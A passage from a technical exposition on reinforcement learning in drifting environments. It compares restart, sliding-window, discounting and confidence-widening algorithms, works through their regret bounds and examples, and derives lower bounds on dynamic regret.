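2·α·log(α/δ), where α = 38.94³·L·D²·S²·A/ε³.

In a fixed world, the corresponding number of steps for UCRL2 grows as 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many steps, compared with about eight times as many when the world changes. For the original robot, with D = 1.25 and ε = 0.01, the UCRL2 guarantee requires seven billion steps. If the world changes once and the diameter stays the same, the SW-UCRL guarantee requires about 45 trillion steps.

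Gajane and colleagues compared SW-UCRL with UCRL2 on the restart schedule of Jaksch and colleagues, and with UCRL2 restarted every W steps. They used 1,000 random worlds with five states and three actions, over 100,000 steps. With two changes, both restarting versions had slightly higher regret than SW-UCRL. With four changes, SW-UCRL again had the lowest regret, and the schedule of Jaksch and colleagues did clearly worse than the other two methods. In the plots, the regret of the two methods tuned with W begins to flatten as they learn each world and rises again at the next change.

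These results are weak evidence for the recommended window. To compute it, Gajane and colleagues replaced the diameter with a lower bound, log_A(S) − 3, which is about −1.5 for these worlds, although a diameter cannot be negative. Even a diameter of 1 would give windows of about 89,000 steps for two changes and 56,000 for four. The changes were only 50,000 and 25,000 steps apart, respectively, so after the first change, windows this long would always have mixed data from different worlds.

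### Variation-aware UCRL

The proofs for both methods rely on stretches in which nothing changes. An environment that drifts at every step has no such stretches, so even a short window mixes data from slightly different environments. Ortner and colleagues deal with this by including the drift in the confidence sets.

Their algorithm, Variation-aware UCRL, admits a candidate model if, for every state-action pair with N visits, its mean reward r̃ and its transition probabilities p̃ satisfy

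|r̃ − r̂| ≤ Ṽ_r + √(8·log(8SAt³/δ) / N)

‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ ≤ Ṽ_p + √(8S·log(8SAt³/δ) / N).

Here r̂ and p̂ are the observed averages, t is the step at which the planning phase starts, and ‖ ‖₁ is the L1 distance. The square-root terms allow for sampling error and shrink with more visits. Ṽ_r and Ṽ_p allow for the variation in rewards and transitions since data collection began, and more visits do not shrink them. In 500 steps of the tunnel's slow decline, the transition probabilities vary by 0.04 in total, which widens the plausible range for the success rate by 0.02 in each direction.

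If the algorithm ran without interruption, the permitted variation would keep growing and the set would become too wide to be useful. It therefore restarts, with a block number i of

⌈i²/V²⌉ steps, where V = V_r + V_p.

For V = 10, the first ten blocks last one step each. By step 1,000,000, the learner has restarted about 670 times and blocks last about 4,500 steps. In general, the block length at step t is about 2.1·(t/V)^(2/3), which follows the rule for W derived above as t grows.

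The proof has five steps.

1. *The set contains every environment in the block.* The observed frequencies are close to the average of the true probabilities at the times of the visits, by the same kind of concentration argument as for UCRL2. This average is in turn within the block's variation of the probabilities at any single step. With high probability, all environments that occur in the block therefore satisfy the two inequalities.
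2. *Optimism still holds.* Any time-dependent policy faces a sequence of environments that all lie in the set. A planner that could choose a different member of the set at every step could reproduce this sequence. The average reward of the most favourable model is therefore at least as high as what the best time-dependent policy can earn per step, apart from a one-time advantage of at most D.
3. *The model's error limits the loss.* The most favourable model and the true environment can each differ from the estimate by the permitted variation plus the sampling radius. Their distance is at most twice this sum. As for UCRL2, an error in the transitions costs at most D times its size. This limit also depends on step 1, since it requires a true environment in the set.
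4. *Adding up a block.* For a block of θ steps with variations v_r and v_p, the regret is at most 32·D·S·√(A·θ·log(8SAθ³/δ)) + 2·θ·(v_r + D·v_p). The first part is the usual square-root loss. The second grows in proportion to the length of the block, which is why the algorithm must restart.
5. *Adding up all blocks.* The square roots of the block lengths sum to at most 1.7·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The stale-data terms sum to at most the length of the longest block times the total variation, which is also of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

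The result is their Theorem 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against the best time-dependent policy is at most

74·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(16S²AT⁵/δ)).

About 54 of the 74 comes from sampling error and the rest from stale data. The new bound has the same order as the one for restarted UCRL2 when the world changes L times, because each change adds at most 3 to V. It is far better for slow drift. The tunnel's decline has V = 0.8 however many small steps it takes, so the regret grows only as T^(2/3) if the same decline is spread over a longer time.

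### Discounting

Restarts and sliding windows give an observation full weight until they discard it. Discounting multiplies its weight by a factor η, slightly below 1, after each step or episode. With η = 0.999 applied at every step, an observation keeps 37 percent of its weight after 1,000 steps and 14 percent after 2,000. The weighted average then has about the same sampling variance as a plain average over a window of 2,000 steps, and the mean age of the data is about 1,000 steps in both.

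Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, apply discounting to episodic tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Their method is model-free: it estimates the value of each action directly instead of the transition probabilities. Before episode t, it works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each step it chooses the coefficients w that minimise

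Σ_τ η^(t−1−τ)·(y_τ − φ_τ·w)² + λ·‖w‖².

The sum runs over all earlier episodes τ. The vector φ_τ holds the features of the state and action at that step of episode τ, and the target y_τ is the reward received plus the current estimate of the next state's value. The factor η^(t−1−τ) is 1 for the latest episode and smaller for older ones. The last term, with λ > 0, keeps the coefficients from growing too large when there is little data.

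The learner then adds a bonus to the value of each action, which is larger where the weighted data are sparse. As old observations lose weight, the bonus rises again for actions the learner has not tried lately, so discounting also makes it recheck actions it once rejected. This would help the robot notice that workers have repaired the bridge.

In effect, the algorithm learns the values of a weighted average of past environments. To bound the difference between this average and the present, Touati and Vincent introduce a window W that appears only in the proof. They limit the error from more recent episodes by the amount of change, and that from older ones by their small remaining weight. Over K episodes of length H, the regret is of order

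d^(5/4)·H²·V^(1/4)·K^(3/4), up to logarithms.

The exponent of K is 3/4 instead of 2/3 because of the shared features. When a learner keeps a separate average for every state-action pair, drift cannot put the average further from the current value than the total change over its data. A least-squares fit can give some past outcomes negative weight, so its error may exceed that total. The proof therefore includes an extra factor of order √W, and stale data add V·W^(3/2) to the regret bound. Balancing this against T/√W gives W = √(T/V) and a regret of V^(1/4)·T^(3/4). With T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, the window would be about 316 steps and the regret about 56,000, ignoring constants.

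Earlier work had claimed the better rate for linear bandits. Touati and Vincent found an error in a 2019 paper on sliding windows by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, and gave counterexamples to the faulty step. Three later papers, on discounting, restarts and randomised exploration with discounting, had repeated the error. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu have since revised their paper to assume orthogonal actions, which keeps the original rate. The weaker guarantee is therefore not specific to discounting, and a restart method for linear MDPs, developed at the same time, has the same rate as Touati and Vincent's.

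In a world with finitely many states, discounting does reach the exponent 2/3. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) analyses KeRNS, a model-based learner that weights each past transition by its age and its similarity to the current state and action. The age weight can be a sliding window or an exponential discount, and one proof covers both. For a finite world, the regret bound over K episodes is of order H²·S·√A·V^(1/3)·K^(2/3). A second version of the bound replaces S·√A by √(SA) but adds terms that matter when K is small. The weights can also differ between parts of the world. If the robot knew that only the tunnel could change, it could forget its tunnel data and keep everything it had learned about the bridge.

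*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) also combines discounting with an explicit transition model, and uses separate exploration bonuses for errors in rewards and in transitions.

### What each method keeps after a change

Suppose the tunnel's success rate jumps from 0.9 to 0.5 and the robot keeps using it. The next table gives the share of the estimate that still comes from before the jump, counting only attempts at the tunnel. The restarting learner discards its data every 2,000 attempts, and the jump occurs 1,000 attempts after a restart. The learner in the last column had made 100,000 attempts before the jump.

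| Attempts since the jump | Restart every 2,000 | Window of 2,000 | Discounting, η = 0.999 | No forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67% | 75% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 25% | 22% | 98.5% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 98.0% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 96.2% |

The estimated rate falls below the bridge's rate of 0.7 when less than half of the weight comes from old data. This takes about 700 attempts with discounting and 1,000 with the window. With restarts, it depends on when the jump comes. The delay is short if the jump comes just before a restart, which discards the old data, or soon after one, when there are few old data to outweigh. The longest delay follows a jump in the middle of a block and lasts 1,000 attempts, as with the window. Just after each restart, the learner also has no data and must explore every action again, which the table doesn't show.

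Touati and Vincent expect restarts to suit abrupt changes and discounting to suit gradual ones, and they cite bandit experiments that support this. But the advantage of restarts depends on their timing. In an experiment by Domingues and colleagues, a simulated agent moved around a disc on which the rewards changed every 2,000 episodes. One baseline was given the time of each change and restarted its reward estimates then. KeRNS wasn't given this information, but its discounting, which halved the weight of an observation about every 110 episodes, let it closely match the baseline's performance. It also outperformed a version without discounting. The transitions stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't test how well discounting keeps a transition model up to date, and the result is an average of only four runs.

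All three methods also forget when nothing has changed. Suppose the original robot, with fixed success rates of 0.8 for the tunnel and 0.5 for the bridge, uses a window of its last 10,000 attempts. Around step 1,000,000, the window must contain about 730 bridge attempts for UCRL2's confidence radius to keep the bridge's highest plausible rate below the tunnel's. The robot has to replace these attempts as they drop out, so it keeps sending about 7 percent of its attempts over the bridge and loses 0.007 parcels per step for as long as it runs. Without a window, UCRL2 would have stopped using the bridge almost entirely.

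*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson, 2025) shows that the standard sliding-window algorithm for bandits has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3) over T steps, whatever the window length, even if the environment changes at most once. Other algorithms achieve about √T in the same environments. The proof combines two cases. In the first, nothing changes and two options are almost equally good, so a short window leads to high regret because the learner has to compare them again and again. In the second, there is one change, and a long window leads to high regret because the upper confidence bounds keep the learner choosing the wrong option for some time afterwards.

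*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* criticizes scheduled restarts for erasing all that the algorithm has learned and for happening at fixed times even if the current policy still works. It proposes partial, adaptive and selective restarts instead, which in experiments reduced dynamic regret by up to 91 percent compared with a model-free algorithm that restarts on a schedule. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* also applies resets and windows to the continuous systems discussed in a later section.

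### The guarantees in numbers

The rule V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) gave about 21,500 for V = 10 and a million steps, but the proven bounds are much larger. For a world with five states and two actions, with δ = 0.05, the bound in Theorem 3 of Ortner and colleagues is 21,500 multiplied by 74 for the constant, by 5 for the states, and by about 12.6 for the square root with the actions and the logarithm. That is about 100 million, even with D = 1, which favours the bound because the diameter of any such world is larger. The regret cannot exceed one million, since the learner can lose at most 1 per step.

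| Algorithm | Assumed drift | Bound at T = 1,000,000 | Bound falls below T after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted UCRL2 | 9 changes | 41 million | 1.5·10¹¹ steps |
| SW-UCRL with the best window | 9 changes | 7.6 million | 6·10⁸ steps |
| Variation-aware UCRL with restarts | V = 10 | 100 million | 2.7·10¹² steps |

The last column assumes that the total drift stays the same as T grows. If the total drift is at most 10, the bound for Variation-aware UCRL takes 2.7 trillion steps to fall below T, which is the point where it rules out a complete loss of reward. With a diameter of 5, this takes about 4·10¹⁴ steps. If the environment instead kept drifting at the original rate of 10 per million steps, the bound would never fall below T.

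As with UCRL2 in a fixed environment, the algorithms may perform far better than these worst-case constants imply. We can use the bounds to compare methods only by how their regret grows with V and T, and we can't use them to guarantee how well a particular system will perform over a realistic period.

Theorem 3 also assumes that Ṽ_r and Ṽ_p equal the true variation in each block, which a learner would rarely know because it has to set them at the start of the block, before the changes happen. It can use upper limits instead, but these then replace the true values in the regret bound. Knowing the total budget V = 10 is not enough. Two distributions are at most 2 apart in L1 distance, so a learner that allowed for a variation of 10 in every block would exclude no transition probabilities.

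Ortner and colleagues also prove a version with Ṽ_r = Ṽ_p = 0, which needs only the total V to set the restart schedule. But its bound contains a different diameter, which can be infinite even when every environment the learner meets has a small diameter. Cheung and colleagues object to requiring the variation of every interval, and instead widen all confidence sets for transitions by the same fixed margin.

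## Why a windowed model needs wider confidence sets

A sliding window limits the age of the data but doesn't ensure that the data are consistent with each other. The learner observes only the outcome of the action it takes, so its estimates for different actions come from different times within the window. Cheung and colleagues found that the resulting model can be unlike the real environment at any of the window's W steps. Getting from one state to another can look almost impossible in the model even if it was easy throughout the window. The fixed margin they add to the confidence sets is meant to deal with this problem.

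### Two routes, one of them always open

The example has two states with two actions in each, and it can be restated for the robot. Suppose the robot now has to use the tunnel or the bridge to cross in either direction, and exactly one of them is open at any time. An open route always works, and a closed one returns the robot to where it started. The robot can always cross in one step by choosing the open route, so the diameter is 1 whichever route is open.

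Suppose that in a window of W = 400 steps, the bridge is open for the first 100 steps and the tunnel for the next 100, and then the pattern repeats. Each of the three switches changes the transition probabilities by an L1 distance of 2, so together they add 6 to V_p. For the first 200 steps, the robot's policy is to take the tunnel from the depot and the bridge from the customer's door. For the last 200, it is to take the bridge from the depot and the tunnel from the door.

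| Steps | Open route | Robot's position | Route it tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | bridge | depot | tunnel | fails 100 times |
| 101 | tunnel | depot | tunnel | crosses to the door |
| 102–200 | tunnel | door | bridge | fails 99 times |
| 201–300 | bridge | door | tunnel | fails 100 times |
| 301 | tunnel | door | tunnel | crosses to the depot |
| 302–400 | tunnel | depot | bridge | fails 99 times |

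From each side, the robot has tried the tunnel 101 times and crossed once, and has tried the bridge 99 times without success. It therefore estimates the chance of crossing as about 1 in 100 for the tunnel and zero for the bridge. The estimated model has a diameter of 101, although a route was open at every step. For a longer window of W steps with the same pattern, the estimated diameter is W/4 + 1.

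The robot tried each route almost only while that route was closed. If it had sampled the routes evenly, averaging over time would have done little harm. Each route was open for half of the 400 steps, so the estimated crossing probabilities would have been about 0.5 and the diameter about 2. Instead, each of the four estimates is correct for the steps when the robot collected the data, but the four were never all correct at the same time.

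Cheung and colleagues chose the policies to fit the schedule of the switches. Their example proves that such a history is possible, but not that a sliding-window version of UCRL2 would produce it or that its regret would be high.

### Why the ordinary confidence set does not help

A wide enough confidence set would still contain models in which crossing is easy, and an optimistic planner would choose one of them. But the set narrows as visits accumulate. Cheung and colleagues use a transition radius of 2·√(2S·log(SAT/δ)/N) for a state-action pair with N visits. With two states, the highest crossing probability in the set is the estimate plus half the radius. The next table applies this to longer versions of the same history, with T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05.

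| Window W | Visits per pair | Diameter of the estimated model | Smallest diameter in the confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 100 | 101 | 1.2 |
| 4,000 | about 1,000 | 1,001 | 3.7 |
| 40,000 | about 10,000 | 10,001 | 12 |
| 400,000 | about 100,000 | 100,001 | 37 |

With a window of 400 steps, the allowance for sampling error is large enough that the confidence set still contains a model with nearly the right diameter. As the window grows, the set eventually excludes such models. Each state-action pair has about W/4 visits in a window of W steps, so the highest plausible crossing probability is of order √((log W)/W), and every model in the set has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W).

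This breaks the regret proof for UCRL2, in which an error in the transition probabilities adds at most about D times its size to the regret. That step requires that no state in the optimistic model is better than another by much more than D. This holds if the confidence set contains at least one model with diameter D, because extended value iteration can then use that model to get from the worse state to the better one. In a fixed environment, the true MDP is such a model.

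In the two-route example, the set contains no such model, so the proof can only limit the regret an error causes to about √(W/log W) times the error's size. The errors are of order √(log W/W), so the product is a constant for any window length W. Over T steps, the bound grows in proportion to T and gives no useful guarantee.

Bandits don't have this problem because they have only one state, so no state can look unreachable from another. A windowed estimate of an action's reward is off by at most the sampling error plus the variation within the window. The learner's loss depends directly on these errors, which aren't multiplied by a diameter.

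Piecewise-stationary worlds avoid the need for wider confidence sets for a different reason. The two-route world is piecewise-stationary, with only three changes in the window, and the robot's model is still wrong. But Gajane and colleagues count up to 2W steps after each change as lost, so their proof allows the model to be wrong during those steps. At all other times, the window holds data from a single world, and the confidence set contains that world. If the environment drifts at every step, every window mixes data from different worlds, and the whole run would count as lost.

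### SWUCRL2-CW step by step

Cheung and colleagues' algorithm is SWUCRL2-CW (sliding-window UCRL2 with confidence widening). It has two parameters, the window length W and the margin η by which it widens its confidence sets.

1. As in SW-UCRL, the learner computes average rewards and transition frequencies from the last W steps only. N is the number of visits to a state-action pair in those steps.
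2. For rewards, it admits every value within 2·√(2·log(SAT/δ)/N) of the average.
3. For transitions, it admits every p̃ whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most 2·√(2S·log(SAT/δ)/N) + η.
4. It plans with extended value iteration, as UCRL2 does.
5. It ends the phase by the same rule as SW-UCRL, and also whenever the step number is a multiple of W.

The margin applies only to the transitions. In the example with a window of 40,000 steps, a margin of 0.2 raises every plausible crossing probability by 0.1, and the smallest diameter in the set falls from 12 to 5.4. But the widened set still contains neither of the two true worlds. Including them would take a margin of about 1.8, which would admit almost any model. The proof instead bounds the regret from such windows in terms of the variation budget.

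If the current transition probabilities lie in the widened set for every state-action pair at the start of a phase, the set contains a model with diameter at most D. The values of any two states in the optimistic model then differ by at most 2D, so the usual regret argument applies. The extra loss per step is of order D times the sum of η and the variation since the window began.

In the second case, the current transition probabilities of some state-action pair lie outside the widened confidence set. With high probability, the sampling error is within the ordinary radius, so the current probabilities differ by more than η from the average of the true probabilities at the times of the visits. They must then differ by more than η from the true probabilities at one of those visits. This change uses up more than η of the transition budget within the last W steps. The proof counts every step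 of such a phase as lost.

The proof must still bound the number of lost steps. Many short phases can start soon after the same change, so counting W lost steps for each phase would count the same steps many times. Cheung and colleagues instead select the first bad phase, then the next one that starts more than W steps later, and so on. The windows before the selected phases do not overlap, and each contains more than η of variation, so there are at most V_p/η selected phases. Every other bad phase starts within W steps of a selected one and lasts at most W steps, so all bad phases cover at most 2·V_p·W/η steps. With V_p = 10 and η = 0.05, there are at most 200 selected phases, and the bad phases cover at most 400W steps.

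### The price of a fixed margin

Without the factors for D, S, A and logarithms, the regret has three main parts:

regret ≈ V·W/η + η·T + T/√W.

The first part is the loss in bad phases, the second is the regret from planning with a widened set, and the third is sampling error. A larger margin η reduces the first and increases the second. These two are equal when η = √(V·W/T), and each is then √(V·W·T). Setting this equal to the sampling error, T/√W, gives W = √(T/V) and η = (V/T)^(1/4), and all three parts become V^(1/4)·T^(3/4). The loss from stale data, V·W, is then √(V·T), which is of lower order.

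With the other factors, Theorem 1 of Cheung and colleagues gives a dynamic regret of order

D·(V + 1)^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4), up to logarithms,

with high probability, provided that the learner has the budgets V_r and V_p to set W and η.

The exponents of V and T match those in Touati and Vincent's bound for linear MDPs, although there they come from features that several states and actions share. For T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, the margin is 0.056 and each part is again about 56,000, compared with 21,500 at the earlier rate of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The new rate is larger by a factor of (T/V)^(1/12), which is 2.6 here and reaches 10 only when T/V is 10¹². To halve the loss per step, the environment must change 16 times more slowly, compared with 8 times at the earlier rate.

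### Whether the margin is necessary

Wei and Luo attribute the slower rate to the constant margin, which adds η to the regret at every step even when the environment does not change. The Variation-aware UCRL of Ortner and colleagues avoids both this added regret and the diameter problem because its confidence sets allow for exactly the variation within each block, but the learner must know that variation in advance.

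Wei and Luo avoid choosing between these two by adapting the margin. Their algorithm, UCRL-ACW (UCRL with adaptive confidence widening), selects η by doubling. The margin stays small in a nearly stationary environment and grows when the environment changes more. The algorithm also sums the widening it has used and stops if the total passes a threshold, which signals that the learner should restart. They recover V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), although the learner needs either the largest diameter or the budget V.

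A short calculation suggests that a windowed model can achieve the faster rate even without a margin. Under the transition probabilities at the start of a phase, the best policy for any trip needs at most D steps on average, and each step reduces the expected remaining time by 1. The averaged model replaces these probabilities with the average of the true probabilities at the times of the visits. If the two sets of probabilities differ by at most v in L1 distance, the expected remaining time after a step rises by at most D·v/2. As long as v is at most 1/D, each step still reduces the remaining time by at least one half on average, so the trip takes at most 2D steps on average. The averaged model therefore has a diameter of at most 2D, and with high probability it lies in the ordinary confidence set.

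The diameter can grow without bound only if the transitions vary by more than 1/D within a window. In the two-route example, 1/D is 1 and the variation is 6. The budget allows at most D·V_p such non-overlapping windows. Counting 2W steps as lost for each gives a total loss of at most 2·D·V_p·W, the same order as the loss from stale data. Balancing this against sampling error gives V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) again. By this argument, the slower rate comes from how the proof uses a fixed margin, not from the averaging itself.

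The problem does not arise in some environments. The longer version of the paper, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), considers worlds in which, for any two states, the same action leads from the first to the second with probability at least ζ at every step. Any average of these probabilities is also at least ζ, no matter when the learner collected its data, so the ordinary confidence set always contains a model with a diameter of at most 1/ζ. The learner can then set η to zero, and its regret is of order (1/ζ)·(V + 1)^(1/3)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(2/3). The two-route world fails this condition because neither route is always open. The condition does hold for a robot that always has a 0.7 probability of crossing its bridge and is certain to return to the depot when it tries.

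Cheung and colleagues apply this result to a shop that restocks a single product while demand changes over time. The state is the stock on the shelf, and the action is the size of the order, which arrives immediately. The shop loses any sale it cannot fill. Suppose that, at all times, every level of demand from zero up to the shelf's capacity has probability at least ζ. If the shop fills a shelf with room for 10 units, demand for 7 leaves 3, so the shop can reach a stock of 3 from any starting point with probability at least ζ. The same holds for every other stock level. The condition is fairly strong, because the 11 demand levels from 0 to 10 share a total probability of at most 1. The upper limit 1/ζ on the diameter is therefore at least 11, and it grows with the size of the shelf.

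The shop also cannot compute the cost of lost sales, because it doesn't observe demand beyond its stock. Cheung and colleagues replace the reward with one the shop can observe. At each step, the new reward's mean exceeds the true mean reward by the same amount for every stock level and order, so the dynamic regret stays the same.

### What the experiments tested

The longer version also reports simulations with two states, two actions and 5,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. One action keeps the learner where it is. The other switches its state with a probability that swings between 0.2 and 0.8, and the rewards swing too. Cheung and colleagues tested all four combinations of slow and fast swings (about 14 and 177 cycles per run) in the rewards and transitions. They compared SWUCRL2-CW with ordinary UCRL2 and with UCRL2 restarted every 292 steps.

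In three settings, SWUCRL2-CW collected at least 20 percent more reward than both baselines. The gain was 12 percent when the transitions changed quickly and the rewards changed slowly. A version that uses a bandit algorithm to tune W and η achieved similar gains and outperformed SWUCRL2-CW in three settings.

The simulations can't separate the effect of the margin from that of the window, although Cheung and colleagues take the results as a demonstration of confidence widening. The second action always changes the state with probability at least 0.2, so this world meets the condition under which their theorem needs no margin. They also do not report a run with η = 0. The formula in their theorem gives a window of only about 13 steps when both swings are slow, and a shorter one in the other settings. With so few visits, the ordinary radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the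 set already contains every possible transition distribution. If the simulations used these settings, the margin had no effect on any plan, and the gains came from forgetting old data quickly.

### Learning values instead of a model

Resets also limit the damage. If every episode ends after H steps and each step earns at most 1, the values of two states can differ by at most H, even in a model where one is hard to reach from the other. H then replaces the diameter in the proof, and an error in the transitions adds at most H times its size to the regret. KeRNS, the model-based learner of Domingues and colleagues, reaches the exponent 2/3 in such tasks without widening its confidence sets by a fixed margin.

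Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, take the two-route example as a reason to abandon the model. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, estimates only the value of each action, which is the total reward expected over the rest of the episode.

1. The learner divides the run into blocks of episodes and discards all estimates at the start of each block. It then sets every value to the highest total reward still possible in the episode.
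2. At each step it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
3. For every combination of state, action and step in the episode, it groups the visits into stages. Each stage is longer than the last by a factor of about 1 + 1/H.
4. At the end of a stage, it computes a new value from that stage alone: the average reward, plus the average estimated value of the next state, plus a bonus for sampling error and a bonus for drift. It keeps the new value only if it is lower than the old one.

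If the rewards vary by v_r and the transitions by v_p within a block, the optimal value of an action changes by at most v_r + H·v_p. A drift bonus of twice this amount keeps the estimates above the true optimal values, so the learner remains optimistic throughout the block.

This seems to require the local variation again, as Variation-aware UCRL does, but Mao and colleagues show that the learner can leave the drift bonus out. The bonus is the same for all actions in a block, so removing it should not change which action looks best. The estimates may then fall below the true optimal values, but only by an amount that the proof can track through the H steps of an episode. The learner still needs the total budget V to choose the length of the blocks. With a refined sampling bonus that uses the observed variance, the regret over T steps is of order

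(S·A)^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

For 100 states and 10 actions, the factor (S·A)^(1/3) in the bound for RestartQ-UCB is 10. The corresponding factor for KeRNS is S·√A, or 316, in its main bound and about 32 in the second version. The RestartQ-UCB bound also has a smaller power of H. Mao and colleagues give two practical reasons to avoid a model. Storing and updating one takes more time and memory, and a learner that can't see other agents' actions can hardly estimate transitions that depend on those actions.

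The two-route example is weaker evidence for their choice. A value learner with the same 400 observations would average the same failed attempts and also estimate that neither route leads anywhere. Restarts and the limit H on all values protect RestartQ-UCB, but a model-based learner for episodic tasks can have both. The proven bound's better dependence on S and A is an advantage, but it relates to the difficulty of learning a large table of probabilities, not to the distortion that drift causes.

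The simulations by Mao and colleagues do not settle the matter either. RestartQ-UCB earned nearly the same rewards as a leading competitor in 0.18 percent of the computing time, but that competitor was also model-free.

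## The least regret any learner can achieve under drift

The bounds so far apply to particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might improve on them. A lower bound limits the possible improvement by showing that every learner incurs at least a certain regret in some environment. The basic lower bound for drifting environments concerns bandits. It scales as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and the best algorithms already match these exponents.

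### A better arm hidden in every block

The proof in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* can be described as a game against an opponent who sets the reward probabilities of a bandit with A actions, or arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The opponent divides the T steps into blocks of n steps and draws one arm at random at the start of each block. During that block, the drawn arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other arm does so with probability 1/2. Because the better arm is redrawn for each block, nothing the learner found out in earlier blocks helps to identify it.

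1. After N attempts at an arm, the observed rate is off by about 1/√N. Telling 1/2 + ε from 1/2 therefore takes about 1/ε² attempts, and searching all the arms takes about A/ε² steps. If ε is somewhat below √(A/n), the block ends before the learner can reliably find the better arm.
2. The learner then loses ε at a fixed share of the steps. With ε ≈ √(A/n), this comes to about √(A·n) per block and T·√(A/n) over all T/n blocks.
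3. Each time the better arm changes, the rates move by ε. The total variation is at most ε·T/n, or about T·√A/n^(3/2).
4. The opponent wants short blocks, because they increase the loss, but short blocks use more variation. The shortest blocks that the budget V allows have n = A^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3) steps. The gap is then (A·V/T)^(1/3).

The loss of about ε per step adds up to

A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

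By the theorem, for any V between 1/A and T/A, every learner has an expected regret of at least a constant times this amount in some world within the budget. A larger gap would let the learner find the better arm early in each block, while a smaller one would reduce the regret from each wrong choice.

For two arms, a million steps and V = 10, the opponent can use blocks of 928 steps and a gap of 0.0093. Detecting a gap this small takes more than 10,000 attempts. A learner that guesses loses about 4,600, and the inequalities in the proof show that no learner can have an expected loss below about 2,800. This bound is about a tenth of A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is 27,100 here.

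The Rexp3 algorithm restarts a standard bandit method at fixed intervals and reaches the same order, apart from a factor of (log A)^(1/3). Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that optimistic bandit algorithms reach the optimal order with periodic resets, a sliding window or discounting. For bandits with a known variation budget, the choice among these three ways of forgetting therefore changes the regret bound only by constant and logarithmic factors.

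Besbes and colleagues also ran Rexp3 on two arms whose rates followed sine curves, with budgets of V = 3·T^β. The theory predicts that regret grows as T^((2+β)/3), which gives exponents of 0.67, 0.83 and 0.97 for β = 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The measured exponents were 0.70, 0.92 and 1.00. They take this as support for the theory, although regret grew somewhat faster than predicted over the range they tested, 3,000 to 40,000 steps.

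### From arms to states

Mao and colleagues extend the argument to MDPs using the hard example that Jaksch and colleagues built for the fixed case. One instance is the machine from the section on measuring change, which breaks down and returns to work with probability 0.01 per step. Suppose the operator can choose among many repair methods, one of which raises the probability of returning to work to 0.011. The opponent changes which method has this higher probability at the start of each block.

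The better method raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.524. Moving this advantage to another method changes the transition probabilities by an L1 distance of only 0.002. In a bandit, moving a gap of 0.024 would use 0.024 of the budget, twelve times as much. The machine needs a smaller change because its diameter is 100.

In a block of n steps, the result of Jaksch and colleagues makes every learner lose about √(D·S·A·n). The gap in the transition probability that produces this loss is about √(S·A/(n·D)). Over T/n blocks, the loss is T·√(D·S·A/n) and the variation is about (T/n)·√(S·A/(n·D)). Setting the variation equal to V and solving for n gives a regret of at least order

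D^(2/3)·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For episodic tasks, Mao and colleagues chain H copies of the two-state world, one for each step of the episode, and reset the learner to the first copy after every episode. The diameter gives way to the length of the episode:

H^(2/3)·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Here T is the number of steps, not episodes, and V is the sum of the changes at each of the H steps of an episode. The rewards stay fixed in both constructions, so drift in the transitions alone is enough to force this much regret.

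Mao and colleagues' episodic lower bound is smaller than the regret bound of their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, by a factor of H^(1/3). They suspect that the lower bound is the weaker of the two. In their construction, all H copies change at once and in the same way. They suggest that an opponent who also varies the transitions within an episode might force more regret.

### When counting changes beats summing them

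The opponent in the bandit proof needs to change the environment many times. With the numbers above, it redraws which arm is better more than 1,000 times in a million steps. An opponent limited to L changes can split the T steps into L + 1 equal stretches and keep the environment fixed within each. The learner's regret is then about √(A·T/(L + 1)) per stretch and about √(A·L·T) in total.

This is below A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) as long as

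L < V^(2/3)·(T/A)^(1/3).

With A = 2 arms, T = 1,000,000 steps and a total change budget of V = 10, counting the changes gives a lower regret rate than summing their sizes if there are fewer than about 370 changes, ignoring constants. This means the average change must be larger than (A·V/T)^(1/3), or 0.027. If ten jumps of the largest possible size, 1, use up the budget, counting gives a rate of about 4,500 and summing gives 27,100. If the same total change is spread over every step, the number of changes, L, is useless as a measure because √(A·L·T) exceeds T.

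*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) proves the √(L·T) lower bound even for arms whose rewards have no randomness and whose gaps are large, so noise is only part of the reason for the bound. Suppose the learner uses an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 but may jump to 1 at any time. The learner can notice the jump only by trying the other arm, and each trial before the jump adds 0.5 to the regret. If it checks every m steps, the checks add 0.5·T/m in total, and each jump goes unnoticed for up to m steps, adding 0.5 per step. With nine jumps in a million steps, checking every 333 steps balances the two sources of regret at 1,500 each, for a total of 3,000, which equals √(9·1,000,000).

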